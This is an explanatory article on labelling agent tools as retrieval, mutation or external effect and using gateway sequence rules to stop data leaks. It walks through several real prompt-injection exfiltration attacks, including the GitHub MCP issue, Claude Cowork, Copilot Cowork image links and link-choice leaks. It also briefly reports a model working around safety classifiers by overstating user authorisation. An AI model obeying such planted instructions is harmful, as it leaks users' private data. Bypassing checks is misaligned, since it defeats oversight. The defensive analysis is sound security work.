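# Labelling AI agents' tools as retrieval, mutation or external effect, and using the labels to block data leaks

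## How permitted tool calls add up to a data leak

An AI agent can leak private data using only actions it has permission to take. Tool labelling is a defence against this kind of leak. Somebody labels each of the agent's tools by whether it brings information in, changes stored records, or reaches someone outside. A program outside the model records which kinds of tool the agent has already used and blocks certain sequences, above all reading followed by sending.

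### Agents, tool calls and the software between them

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. On its own, a language model only produces text. To let it act, engineers give it a list of named functions, such as one that searches a database and one that sends email, and a format for requesting them. Each request, which gives a function's name and arguments, is a tool call. In the cycle that *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes, the model proposes a call based on its context, which is all the text available to it. Ordinary software then runs the call and adds the result to the context for the next round. Nobody fixes the order of the calls in advance, because the model chooses each one based on earlier results, some of which come from strangers.

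A session is a series of tool calls that share one context. If a security layer monitors the session, the calls also share one record of what has happened so far. Anything the agent reads at the start of a session can appear in an email it writes at the end.

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The maker of a calendar or a code-hosting site writes an MCP server that offers tools, and any application that supports the protocol can connect to it. Ntousakis (2026), in *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, cites a directory that listed more than 16,000 servers in mid-2025 and notes that the protocol offers little protection when an agent deals with outside components.

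Some companies therefore put a gateway between the model and its tools. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which can block it. Setting one up can be as simple as replacing the servers' addresses in the application's configuration file with the gateway's address. Text in the model's context can't override the gateway's rules. Muruaga contrasts this with prompts like "always ask before deleting", which a model may ignore and a later instruction may override.

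### Instructions from strangers

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains why it works in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request, the developer's instructions and everything the tools have fetched reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers mark where each part begins, and training makes models more likely to respect the marks. But the marks are also tokens, and no outside software makes the model respect them. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, which an attacker can also write.

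Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. The user asks the agent to summarise the inbox. If the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had asked for that. Security people call this exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they needn't pick a victim.

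The best models now resist most of these attacks. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded in 0.1% of cases, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded in 1.0%. The strongest model from any other developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. In the scenarios that tested tool use, rather than coding or operating a screen, Fable 5.1's rate after fifteen attempts was 0.0%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives November 9 as the release date of its successor, Fable 5.2.

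The risk remains despite that zero. Gray Swan drew its attacks from earlier competitions, and Anthropic itself warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Success rates also depend heavily on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that pursue a fixed goal with injections whose goal is close to what the user wanted. On AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for agents under attack, fixed-goal injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8% of the time at the first attempt. Injections that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task succeeded 13.7% of the time at the first attempt and 32.4% within three attempts. The same change raised the first-attempt rate against Claude Opus 5 from 0.7% to 3.4%. Nearby goals that were outright harmful succeeded less often, at 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4% for Claude Opus 5. Still, a company whose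 agent reads thousands of incoming emails a day can't treat any of these rates as negligible.

### The attack on the GitHub server

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or a suggestion) on a public repository. GitHub publishes an official MCP server that lets an agent read issues, open files and propose changes on a user's behalf.

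*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, describes how two of the company's researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, turned the GitHub MCP server against an invented user with demonstration repositories. The user had a public repository with a small Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects, and used Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

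The researchers first filed an issue on the game's repository, worded like a fan's suggestion. According to Willison's transcription in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they wrote that the project was amazing but its author lacked recognition, and suggested fixing this by first reading the README file, a repository's front page, of everything the author had made. In Ntousakis's version of the rest, they asked for a chapter about the author to be added to the README, with personal information, on the grounds that the author doesn't care about privacy. They also asked for a list of all the author's other projects.

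The user then made a harmless request to look at the open issues in the public repository. Ntousakis names the tool calls that follow in such an attack.

| Tool call | What it does in the attack | Why a permission check lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| `list_issues` | Fetches the open issues, including the planted one | The user has just asked for exactly this |
| `list_repositories` | Lists every repository the user's access key opens | Owners may list their own repositories |
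| `get_file_contents` | Reads the README files, a private one among them | The key covers private repositories |
| `create_or_update_file` | Writes the private details into the public README | Owners may edit their own README |

In Invariant Labs' run, the new text appeared as a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read on the public page. The pull request contained the name of a private project, the user's salary, and their plan to move to South America.

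heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, and that the agent could open private repositories because the server works through the user's own account. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve every call, although many people choose "Always Allow" and stop looking. An attentive user who read the fourth call in full might well have recognised the salary and stopped the call, but only by using knowledge from outside it. A program that examines the fourth call by itself has only a paragraph of text bound for a README, which is normal content for a README. To identify the paragraph as a leak, the program needs information showing that an earlier call fetched its contents from somewhere private.

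Later, in August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that it would scan the contents of individual MCP tool calls involving public repositories for secrets, such as access tokens that a prompt-injected agent might paste into a public comment. This can prevent a serious kind of leak because credentials tend to have a recognisable format. A salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't, so a scan of this sort would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration.

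Muruaga argues more generally that conventional access control checks each request separately against permissions that stay fixed for the whole session. Whether those permissions depend on the user's role or on other attributes of the user and the resource, the system keeps no record of the user's earlier actions. An access token that allows reading documents and sending email contains no rule against emailing out what was read. Muruaga classes such leaks as authorisation failures, which remain possible however well the model resists injection, because the permissions allow them.

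Invariant Labs proposed a sample rule that compares each call with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the agent accesses a second repository in the same session. Under that rule, the agent could have read the planted issue but not the private README. However, the rule also prevents a programmer from having the agent carry a fix from one repository to another in one session.

### The lethal trifecta

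On June 16, 2025, three weeks after the GitHub report, Willison gave the pattern its best-known name, the "lethal trifecta". Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each ability is common and has good uses, but an attacker can trick an agent that has all three into handing over the data. The GitHub server supplied all three by itself: private repositories, public issues that anyone can write, and pull requests that anyone can read.

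Willison defines the third ability, external communication, broadly. It includes sending an email, but also making any web request, loading an image from an outside address, or showing the user a link to click, because the web address in each of these last three can contain stolen text. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had already found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The makers fixed nearly all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

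A user who assembles tools from several MCP servers has no such maker to turn to. Each server may be sound, but nobody designed or tested the combination. Willison is scornful of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, which he says is a failing grade in web security. He advises such users to avoid the combination altogether.

This diagnosis is hard to fault, but following it as advice is difficult, because an office assistant is of little use unless it can read mail, look up company records and send messages. Anyone can check for the trifecta before an agent starts by reading its list of tools, but that shows only what the agent could do. Whether data leaks depends on which tools the agent uses in a session, and in what order. A defence that tracks the order can in principle leave an agent all three abilities and intervene only when a session combines them.

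### An account manager's assistant

Suppose an account manager has an AI assistant with six tools. `search_crm` looks up records in the company's customer database (CRM), and `update_crm` changes them. `read_email` opens messages in the manager's inbox, and `get_webpage` fetches a page from the internet. `send_email` sends a message to any address, and `share_file` gives somebody outside the company access to a document. This ordinary set of tools has the full trifecta. `read_email` alone provides two parts of it, because an inbox holds both confidential messages and messages from strangers.

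Three pieces of work will serve as test cases.

- **Workflow A.** The manager asks for a quote for a customer. The agent reads that customer's record with `search_crm` and emails the quote to the customer with `send_email`.
- **Workflow B.** The agent opens a planted message with `read_email`. Following the instructions in it, the agent pulls the customer list with `search_crm` and sends it to a stranger with `send_email`.
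- **Workflow C.** The agent reads a customer's website with `get_webpage` and uses `update_crm` to add a note about a new office to the internal record.

Workflow A is routine for the assistant and workflow B is a serious data leak, yet both contain `search_crm` followed by `send_email`. They differ in who receives the message, how much data goes out, and whose idea it was to send it, and the tool names show none of these differences. A rule that blocks every outgoing message once the agent has read something would stop both. It would allow workflow C, since nothing in it leaves the company, although a dishonest website could still put a false note into the record.

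Leaks also happen without an attacker. In workflow A, the agent might confuse two customers with similar names and send one firm's negotiated prices to its competitor. Or it might use `share_file` on a whole folder when the customer needed one page. Agents also sometimes overstep during ordinary work. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards), Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic does not describe them as data leaks, but similar behaviour could cause an accidental leak.

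This sort of accident can happen with only two parts of the trifecta, private data and a way to send it out. Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent such accidents, because the agent has no injected instruction to resist.

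## What counts as retrieval, mutation or external effect

Before a gateway can block an agent from reading data and then sending it, someone has to decide which tools read and which send. Tool names are a poor guide. `get_webpage` sounds like it only reads, but it can also send data out of the company, and `update_crm` publishes what it writes if customers can see the record.

It works better to ask three questions about each call, supposing that the call succeeds:

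- **Retrieval:** does the call bring information into the agent's context?
- **Mutation:** does the call change stored state inside the system's boundary?
- **External effect:** can anyone outside the boundary observe the call or feel its consequences?

The answer can be yes to more than one of these.

The labels stay usable because they cover only what a tool does when a call succeeds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which rates agents' actions on a five-level scale from no effect to irreversible, also rates only calls that do what the agent requested. Without that limit, a search tool would count as destructive because a bug in it might wipe the database, and every tool would end up with every label.

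Retrieval changes the agent's context, while mutation changes something in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the same distinction between an agent's epistemic state and its world state. The epistemic state is the context, including any information the agent has gathered, and software can always roll it back by truncating the context. The world state is what the agent has changed in the outside world, and software can only partly restore it.

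It makes sense to reserve the retrieval label for tools that return content the agent didn't already have. Nearly every tool returns at least a confirmation such as "message sent", so if confirmations counted, the label wouldn't distinguish between tools. Some update functions return the whole record after changing one field, and an `update_crm` built that way is both a retrieval tool and a mutation tool.

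### Where the boundary runs

Whether a call is a mutation or an external effect depends on the boundary, which somebody has to choose. Suppose the account manager's assistant emails a colleague in accounts. If the boundary runs around the manager's laptop, the call is an external effect. If it runs around the company, the call is a mutation, because it only changes a mailbox inside the boundary. If the company also treats its law firm as an insider, emailing the lawyers is a mutation too.

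Researchers draw the boundary between local and external actions in quite different places. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) draws it around the web browser that an agent operates, so a change to the page on screen is local and a request to a server is external. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) draws it around the user's own accounts, so reading the user's mail or bank data counts as local, even though a mail provider or bank would normally hold that data on its own servers.

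In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a system for running agents in which a human approves the web hosts that an agent may reach and the remote code repositories that it may send changes to. The system lets traffic to these destinations through without review, even though the traffic can't be undone once sent. They warn that approving a destination doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

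A list of allowed domains can also let data reach people the user doesn't trust. Willison describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could contact only certain domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor gave the agent an attacker's API key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The email product Superhuman had a similar gap because it allowed requests to a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect the responses. A boundary for preventing leaks should therefore depend on who can read the data after it is sent, which often means listing allowed accounts instead of domains.

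The width of the boundary is a trade-off. With a narrow boundary, ordinary messages to colleagues count as external effects, so a rule that blocks external effects will block a lot of office work. The same rule gives no protection inside a wide boundary. If the boundary is the whole company, for example, emailing one employee's salary to another is a mutation, and the rule allows it. People also easily forget that if the agent's model runs on another firm's servers, that firm receives everything in the context. Retrieval would then be a disclosure unless the company counts the model's provider as an insider.

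### Changes to roll back and messages to hold

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same three categories while working on the broader problem of how to stop an agent's mistakes from becoming permanent. Cordon is software that intercepts the agent's outgoing tool calls. It treats each task like a database transaction and makes nothing final until it has checked the whole task.

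It sorts what happens during the task into three kinds of object. A result object is any value that a tool returns, or that the agent derives from such a value, such as a file's contents or a summary of them. A mutation is a local write, deletion or change of settings. An effect object is an action that makes information or behaviour externally visible, such as a message, a network request or the final answer to the user.

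Cordon treats mutations and effects differently because it can reverse only the mutations. When the agent edits a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy. The agent reads from that copy afterwards, so it can continue as if the edit were real. If the task passes the checks, Cordon moves the change into the real workspace; otherwise it discards the copy. This doesn't work for an email, which can't be undone once the recipient has read it. Cordon instead holds the email in an outbox, along with its destination and a record of which results went into it, and sends it only after the checks.

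One example is an agent that diagnoses an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for programs), summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal, but the message is based on a summary of text that contains the key and could therefore expose it. Cordon can check for this while the message is still in the outbox.

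Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks, each with a built-in risk. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon was designed for, so the result shows that the mechanism works as intended, but the same rate shouldn't be expected elsewhere.

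A sequence rule is much simpler than Cordon, but the same difference in reversibility justifies separating mutations from external effects. If the agent writes a wrong note into the customer database, someone can correct it the next day, but sending the customer list to a stranger can't be undone, so the call has to be blocked before it runs.

Mutations still need care. Cordon can reverse only changes that pass through its shadow copy, and it blocks other changes or records them as exceptions. Rolling back can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, they erased whatever a colleague had added since.

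### Reads that also send

Under the lethal trifecta, any web request counts as external communication, because the address can contain stolen text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how a malicious page can get an agent to load an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end, which the attacker then reads in the site's logs. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background while an image loads.

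So `get_webpage` is both a retrieval tool and an external-effect tool. Shavit reached a similar conclusion when he sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by reading their descriptions. He counted 44 local reads, which look up the user's own data and have no outward effect, and 24 writes or outward actions. He called the remaining tool, `get_webpage`, an external read.

Shavit wanted to let harmless lookups skip a security check, reasoning that a read planted by an attacker does no damage until the agent writes or sends something. `get_webpage` still had to be checked, and exempting it weakened the defence in his tests. The low count of external reads is weak evidence about other systems, because a benchmark contains only the tools its makers wrote. His group of 24 is also too coarse for a sequence rule, which must distinguish writes that stay inside the boundary from writes that leave it.

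Iqbal is stricter still about fetching. He lists thirteen effects that a browser action can have, and classes both FETCH (loading a resource) and SEND-REQUEST as external. A browser may already hold a copy of the resource and not need to send a request, but he treats every FETCH as if it sends one.

Search engines raise the same problem, though less visibly, because the query goes to the company that runs the search. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much queries can reveal. They wrote 1,001 research tasks, most of which made an agent alternate between private company documents and the public web. A second model played an observer who saw only the agent's web queries, in order.

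In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth of an invented retailer's online traffic in 2020. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document, then searches the web for something else that was 15%. No single query states that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who reads them together can guess it.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer got at least part of a private fact right in 34.0% of runs, although nobody had attacked the agent. Training that penalised leaks cut this to 6.5% and also improved the agent's answers. Gurung and colleagues call their set-up a stress test, since a real observer might see only some of the queries. Even so, a web search tool should have both labels unless the company trusts the search provider as an insider. OpenAI seems to agree about the risk. According to its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, its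 check on outgoing web addresses also covers searches in Deep Research.

### Writes that outsiders can read

In the GitHub attack, the agent leaked a salary by editing a file. `create_or_update_file` counts as a mutation when the repository is private and as an external effect when it is public. The label for editing a shared document or a wiki page likewise depends on whether it is private or public.

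MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this as a general technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, under the name *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086). An attacker gets the agent to put sensitive information into the parameters of a tool that can write, and the tool delivers it to an inbox, document or server that the attacker controls. Variants include sending emails, modifying documents, updating CRM records and generating images or videos. MITRE added the entry in September 2025 and now rates its maturity as "Realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in real incidents.

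CRM records belong on that list because many customer databases have a portal where customers can see part of their own record. If `update_crm` writes to a field that appears there, the call publishes what it writes. An update might also trigger an automatic email. MITRE has a separate entry, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, for attacks that use an agent's tools to wipe data. A tool that can write may therefore pose two unrelated risks, leaking data and destroying it, and a company that labels it only as a mutation has considered only the destruction.

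The external effect of a calendar invitation is easy to miss. Adding an event to one's own calendar is a mutation, but if the event has a guest from another firm, the calendar service usually emails the guest the title and description. An attacker can get the agent to put anything in the description.

Waghmare and Sufi's scale rates a call as irreversible if it is meant to deliver content to outsiders. If a call changes something and incidentally sends a notification, they rate it by how easily someone can reverse the change. They concede that the distinction between these cases needs clearer guidance. The convention is reasonable for deciding what a user can undo, since the user can cancel the meeting. It is a poor fit for preventing leaks, because the notification leaks the data whatever the call's main purpose.

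A message can leak data even when its only recipient is the user. Microsoft assumed otherwise in Copilot Cowork, its agent for office work, which asked for approval before sending most messages but not before sending messages to the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that exploited this exception. The researchers hid five lines of instructions in a skill file, a set of written directions that users upload to the agent. Following them, the agent collected download links that work for anyone who has them, then posted a Teams message to the user with those links inside the addresses of images. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. The attack worked in all five trials.

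Neither the sender nor the recipient was an outsider, and the data leaked later, when a different program displayed the message. An agent's plain reply can leak data in the same way. PromptArmor found that apps that preview links, such as Telegram and Slack, may contact the linked site as soon as the agent replies, even if nobody clicks the link. The question about external effects therefore has to cover what other software will automatically do with the output. A message to oneself counts as a mutation only if the program that displays it loads nothing from outside.

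### Calls that contain a program

When a tool accepts code as its argument, the tool's name hardly limits what a call can do. SQL, the language of most databases, is a mild example. A query that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function. In the database system PostgreSQL, functions are categorised as VOLATILE by default, and according to PostgreSQL's *Function Volatility Categories*, such a function "can do anything, including modifying the database". Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't accept an opening SELECT as proof that a query is read-only. An account without write permission is much better evidence.

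A shell can run any command on a computer, so it can read, write and send data. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent investigating a fault in a shop's checkout ran a helper command that looked routine but also added data to a file in the computer's remote login settings. The agent's request didn't mention that file.

Iqbal classes running a script, submitting a form and following a link as undetermined, because the effect depends on the case. Six of his thirteen effects fall into this group. A gateway still has to allow or refuse each call, and it has to treat an undetermined one as a possible external effect, since an attacker would otherwise send everything through the shell.

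Developers can instead change a tool so that a milder label is accurate. For example, the standard shell in Eisenach and colleagues' system has no network access, so its commands can read and write data but can't send it. The system still reviews every shell command by default, because it can't undo them.

### One label or several

A company has to decide whether a tool that does more than one thing keeps all its labels or only the most serious one. Iqbal assigns a single category, as do Waghmare and Sufi. If a browser step has several effects, Iqbal's external category takes precedence, followed by undetermined. Waghmare and Sufi use the highest level that applies.

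A single label is easier to read and to write rules for. It is also enough when the only decision is whether a human should approve the call, because that depends on the call's worst effect. In a sequence rule, though, the label determines both whether the call may go ahead and what the gateway records about the session for later.

A precedence order can make the gateway's record of what the agent has done incomplete. Suppose `update_crm` returns the whole customer record. If labels are ranked by how hard an action is to undo, mutation ranks above retrieval, so the tool's single label is mutation. When the agent updates a phone number, it receives the full customer record, but the gateway records no retrieval. If the agent then calls `send_email`, the rule is not triggered and the customer record can go out. Ranking retrieval above mutation closes this gap but hides the change from any rule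 meant to protect stored data, so no single order suits both purposes.

Eisenach and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a list of the kinds of access each tool uses, such as reading files or contacting the network. They call this list the tool's footprint. Their system works out a single review level from the list, which stays available for other uses. Waghmare and Sufi's scale puts fetching a web page at the lowest level, "no effect", so the part of their software that watches whole sessions separately tracks whether a call can send data out. This tracking accounted for all the extra attacks that part caught compared with a simple split into reads and writes.

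`share_file` shows even more clearly why labels should be sets. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send a customer one product sheet. In its first call of the session, the assistant uses `share_file` on the whole folder, which also holds other customers' prices. A rule that blocks an external effect after an earlier retrieval can't stop this, because there was no earlier call and `share_file` both retrieved and disclosed the data.

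`share_file` should also have the retrieval label, which means extending the definition of retrieval slightly. The file server opens the folder to the customer, so the contents may never enter the agent's context, but the call draws on stored private data just as a search would. If the gateway adds a call's own labels to the session's record before applying the rule, instead of afterwards, `share_file` counts as a complete sequence by itself.

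Applied strictly, this rule would make the gateway refuse every web page, because `get_webpage` also has both labels. Even if the gateway looked only at earlier calls, the agent could open one page but not a second. This happens because the retrieval label doesn't distinguish a customer's record from a public news article. A company that wants its agent to browse must either separate private from public retrieval or look at more than the tool's name.

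Another option is to remove tools that combine retrieval with external effect. Eisenach and colleagues follow the principle that no process that can read private data may also send it. In their system, a container (a sealed-off environment for running programs) that can read private source code gets no network access. However, the human in charge can override the principle and give one agent both the source code and access to any web host.

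### Fixed labels and labels that depend on the arguments

A fixed label is set once for each tool, so it is quick to check and nothing the model writes can alter it. To be safe, it has to reflect the worst thing the tool can do, including through rarely used options. In Waghmare and Sufi's own review of tool labels, an AI assistant had suggested the lowest level for `browser_find`, a browser tool, and had missed that the tool can take a filename for its output.

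A computed label depends on the arguments of each call. A gateway could treat `send_email` to a colleague as a mutation and `send_email` to a stranger as an external effect. Iqbal computes labels this way for typing in a browser. Typing in an ordinary field of the site is a local change, but typing in a frame that belongs to another company is an external effect, because that company can read the text.

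Waghmare and Sufi's software combines the two methods. Each tool starts at a level based on its broadest effect, and rules can assign a lower level to particular forms of the call. The software applies the first rule that matches, keeps the starting level if none does, and gives unrecognized tools the highest level. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that rules that lower the level describe a narrow form of the call known to be safe. A rule that only checks for dangerous words will miss the ones its author didn't think of.

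Web addresses show how hard it is to write such a rule. OpenAI considered using a list of trusted sites but found it inadequate, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can begin on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. It decided to check the exact address instead. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, collects addresses that are already public. The agent can load these addresses automatically, but for any other address it must find an alternative or get the user's approval.

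Anthropic uses a related rule for `web_fetch`, which Claude uses to open web pages. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that the tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. This blocks the simple attack in which Claude attaches private text to an address and loads the result. But the tool also accepted links on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul exploited that. His site told Claude to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory with one link for each letter. Claude spelled out the answer by choosing links, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

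The attacker had written every address in that attack in advance, and the agent leaked information through its choice of which ones to request. If an agent can pick freely among *k* links, each request can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits. With one link for each of 26 letters, that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter per request, so an eight-letter name takes eight requests. The same trick might work against a collection of public addresses if an attacker published the pages first and waited for the crawler to find them. A check on arguments can slow such a leak a great deal without stopping it completely.

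Sometimes a call's arguments aren't enough to determine its label. A call to `create_or_update_file` names a repository, but the gateway has to look up on GitHub whether that repository is public. The repository's visibility may also change later, if the owner makes a private repository public while the agent's text is still in it.

It is probably safest to give each tool a fixed set of labels based on the worst it can do, and to let a call's arguments reduce that set only when there is positive evidence that the call is harmless. The table applies this to the account manager's assistant. It treats the company as the boundary and counts the firms that host the company's email and customer database as insiders. Each tool's single label is the first that applies in an order suited to preventing leaks: external effect, retrieval, mutation.

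| Tool | Set of labels | Single label | What would change the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_crm` | Retrieval | Retrieval | If an outside firm can see the queries, add external effect |
| `update_crm` | Mutation | Mutation | If it returns the whole record, add retrieval; if customers can see the field or get a notice, add external effect |
| `read_email` | Retrieval | Retrieval | If it loads outside images or sends read receipts, add external effect |
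| `get_webpage` | Retrieval, external effect | External effect | If the exact address is already public, the external effect is much smaller but remains possible |
| `send_email` | External effect | External effect | If it goes only to colleagues and their mail program loads nothing from outside, replace with mutation |
| `share_file` | Retrieval, mutation, external effect | External effect | If the tool can share only with colleagues, remove external effect |

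## Other ways to divide tools

The labels retrieval, mutation and external effect are meant to stop leaks, but most labels that developers already use have a different purpose, usually to decide when an agent should stop and ask for confirmation. A company with hundreds of tools might still want to reuse its existing labels instead of relabelling every tool. Whether that would work depends on which leaks and kinds of damage the existing labels can express.

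### The four MCP hints

Since March 2025, developers of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The client, the application that connects to the server, can read these hints before it runs any tool. The MCP reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* defines the hints and their default values.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool creates, updates and deletes nothing | False |
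| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, such as deleting or overwriting, and not only additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as web search does (a memory tool doesn't) | True |

The hints about whether a tool may destroy data and whether it is safe to repeat matter only for tools that make changes. Each hint defaults to its riskiest value, so a client should treat a tool without hints as one that makes changes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

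Clients use the hints mainly to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports that Copilot in the code editor VS Code asks the user before running any tool that lacks `readOnlyHint: true`. The hints suit this job well enough, since a client can run a search immediately and warn the user before running `delete_file`.

The hints are much less useful against leaks, even when the server's author fills them in honestly. Suppose the account manager's assistant gets a seventh tool, `get_opening_hours`, which looks up the company's opening hours in an internal database. It changes nothing and its domain is closed, so it has the same hints as `search_crm`. Emailing a stranger the customer list would do serious harm, unlike emailing the opening hours, but the client can't tell from the hints which of the two tools reads private data.

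`openWorldHint` has a different fault, which Dumbris also points out. It combines receiving untrusted content with sending data out. The hint is true for both `get_webpage`, which can bring in a stranger's instructions, and `send_email`, which can carry a secret away. Adding `readOnlyHint` only partly separates the two. A client that assumed read-only open-world tools only receive data would classify `send_email` correctly, but it would treat `get_webpage` as harmless reading, although that tool also sends data in the address it requests. If its author had set `readOnlyHint` to true, Copilot would run it without asking, whatever the address contained.

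In a blog post of March 2026, the Model Context Protocol project suggests a partial workaround for private data. A client could watch for sessions that mix closed-world tools for reading data with open-world tools for communication. This assumes that closed-world data is private, which is often reasonable. But the workaround misses private data on an outside service, such as the private repositories in the GitHub attack, if the server's author classes GitHub as open-world. The project concedes that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine for one server and anything beyond the corporate network for another.

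*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a census of 98,291 registered tools, which found that servers widely supply hints but that the hints are too coarse to show what a call does at the boundary.

### Proposals for the missing hints

Dumbris summarises three additional tool hints that MCP developers discussed in March 2026. `sensitiveHint` would mark a tool that accesses sensitive data, such as passwords or financial records, and `egressHint` would mark one that can send data outside the system. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. With the first two, a client could tell `search_crm` from `get_opening_hours`, and could detect that `get_webpage` both receives and sends data.

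SEP-1913, a more ambitious proposal on trust and sensitivity by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would mark what a tool returns as well as the tool itself. (SEPs, or Specification Enhancement Proposals, are the formal route for changing the protocol.) Morrow's summary, on the page of his companion proposal *SEP-1862*, lists marks for sensitive data, private data, open-world content and malicious activity, and a record of where the content came from. Each item in a list of search results could have its own marks. `read_email` would no longer need the same label for a confidential contract and a newsletter.

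A mark on a result comes too late to stop the call that fetched the result, but this hardly matters for a rule about sequences of calls, because the rule acts on the later call that sends data. SEP-1913 also has rules for carrying marks forward through a session. According to Dumbris, sensitivity can rise but never fall, and a yes-or-no mark stays true once any result has set it.

SEP-1862 addresses tools whose behaviour depends on their arguments. A single `manage_files` tool that can both read and delete has to be marked destructive for every call. Under the proposal, the client could send the server the arguments first and get back hints for that call. This resembles the computed labels of Waghmare and Sufi, except that the server supplies the hints.

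Neither proposal has advanced far in the formal process. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 20, 2026, lists both as drafts. In Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, the official index, "draft" means a proposal has a sponsor and is under informal review. A new version of the protocol came out on July 28, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints, so the original four remained. The same version removed sessions from the protocol itself, so if a rule depends on what a session has already read, the client or a gateway has to keep track of it.

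A company that runs both the server and the client can add its own labels now, using `_meta`, a field in MCP tools for custom information. Off-the-shelf clients will ignore these labels because they don't recognise the keys.

The project's March post also quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who proposed one flag for each part of the lethal trifecta: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. The software running the agent would never allow all three in one chain of actions. These flags split retrieval in two and drop mutation.

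If only the company's staff write the customer records, workflow A has private data and a way to send data out but no untrusted content, so the rule allows the quote. Workflow B begins with a stranger's email and has all three, so the rule stops it. The plain rule against sending after retrieval would stop both. However, the flags don't catch accidents such as sending one customer's prices to another. They also don't record changes to stored data, so no rule based on them can address the false note in workflow C.

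### Categories based on damage

GitLab, a code-hosting service like GitHub, sorts agents' tools into three categories that nearly anyone could apply. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the feature, which is still in beta. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify something, and delete tools remove something, possibly permanently. By default, read tools run without asking the user, while write and delete tools wait for the user's approval. An administrator can change the setting for each tool or ban a tool, which hides it from the agent.

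The categories capture little besides damage to stored data. In the GitHub attack, an agent with these defaults would read the planted issue and the private README without asking. It would ask before writing to the public README, which gives the user a real chance to stop the leak. But it would show the same kind of prompt before editing a private file, because both edits are writes, and a user who approves dozens of harmless edits a day may well approve the leaking one too. Any tool that sends data while appearing to read would run without a prompt.

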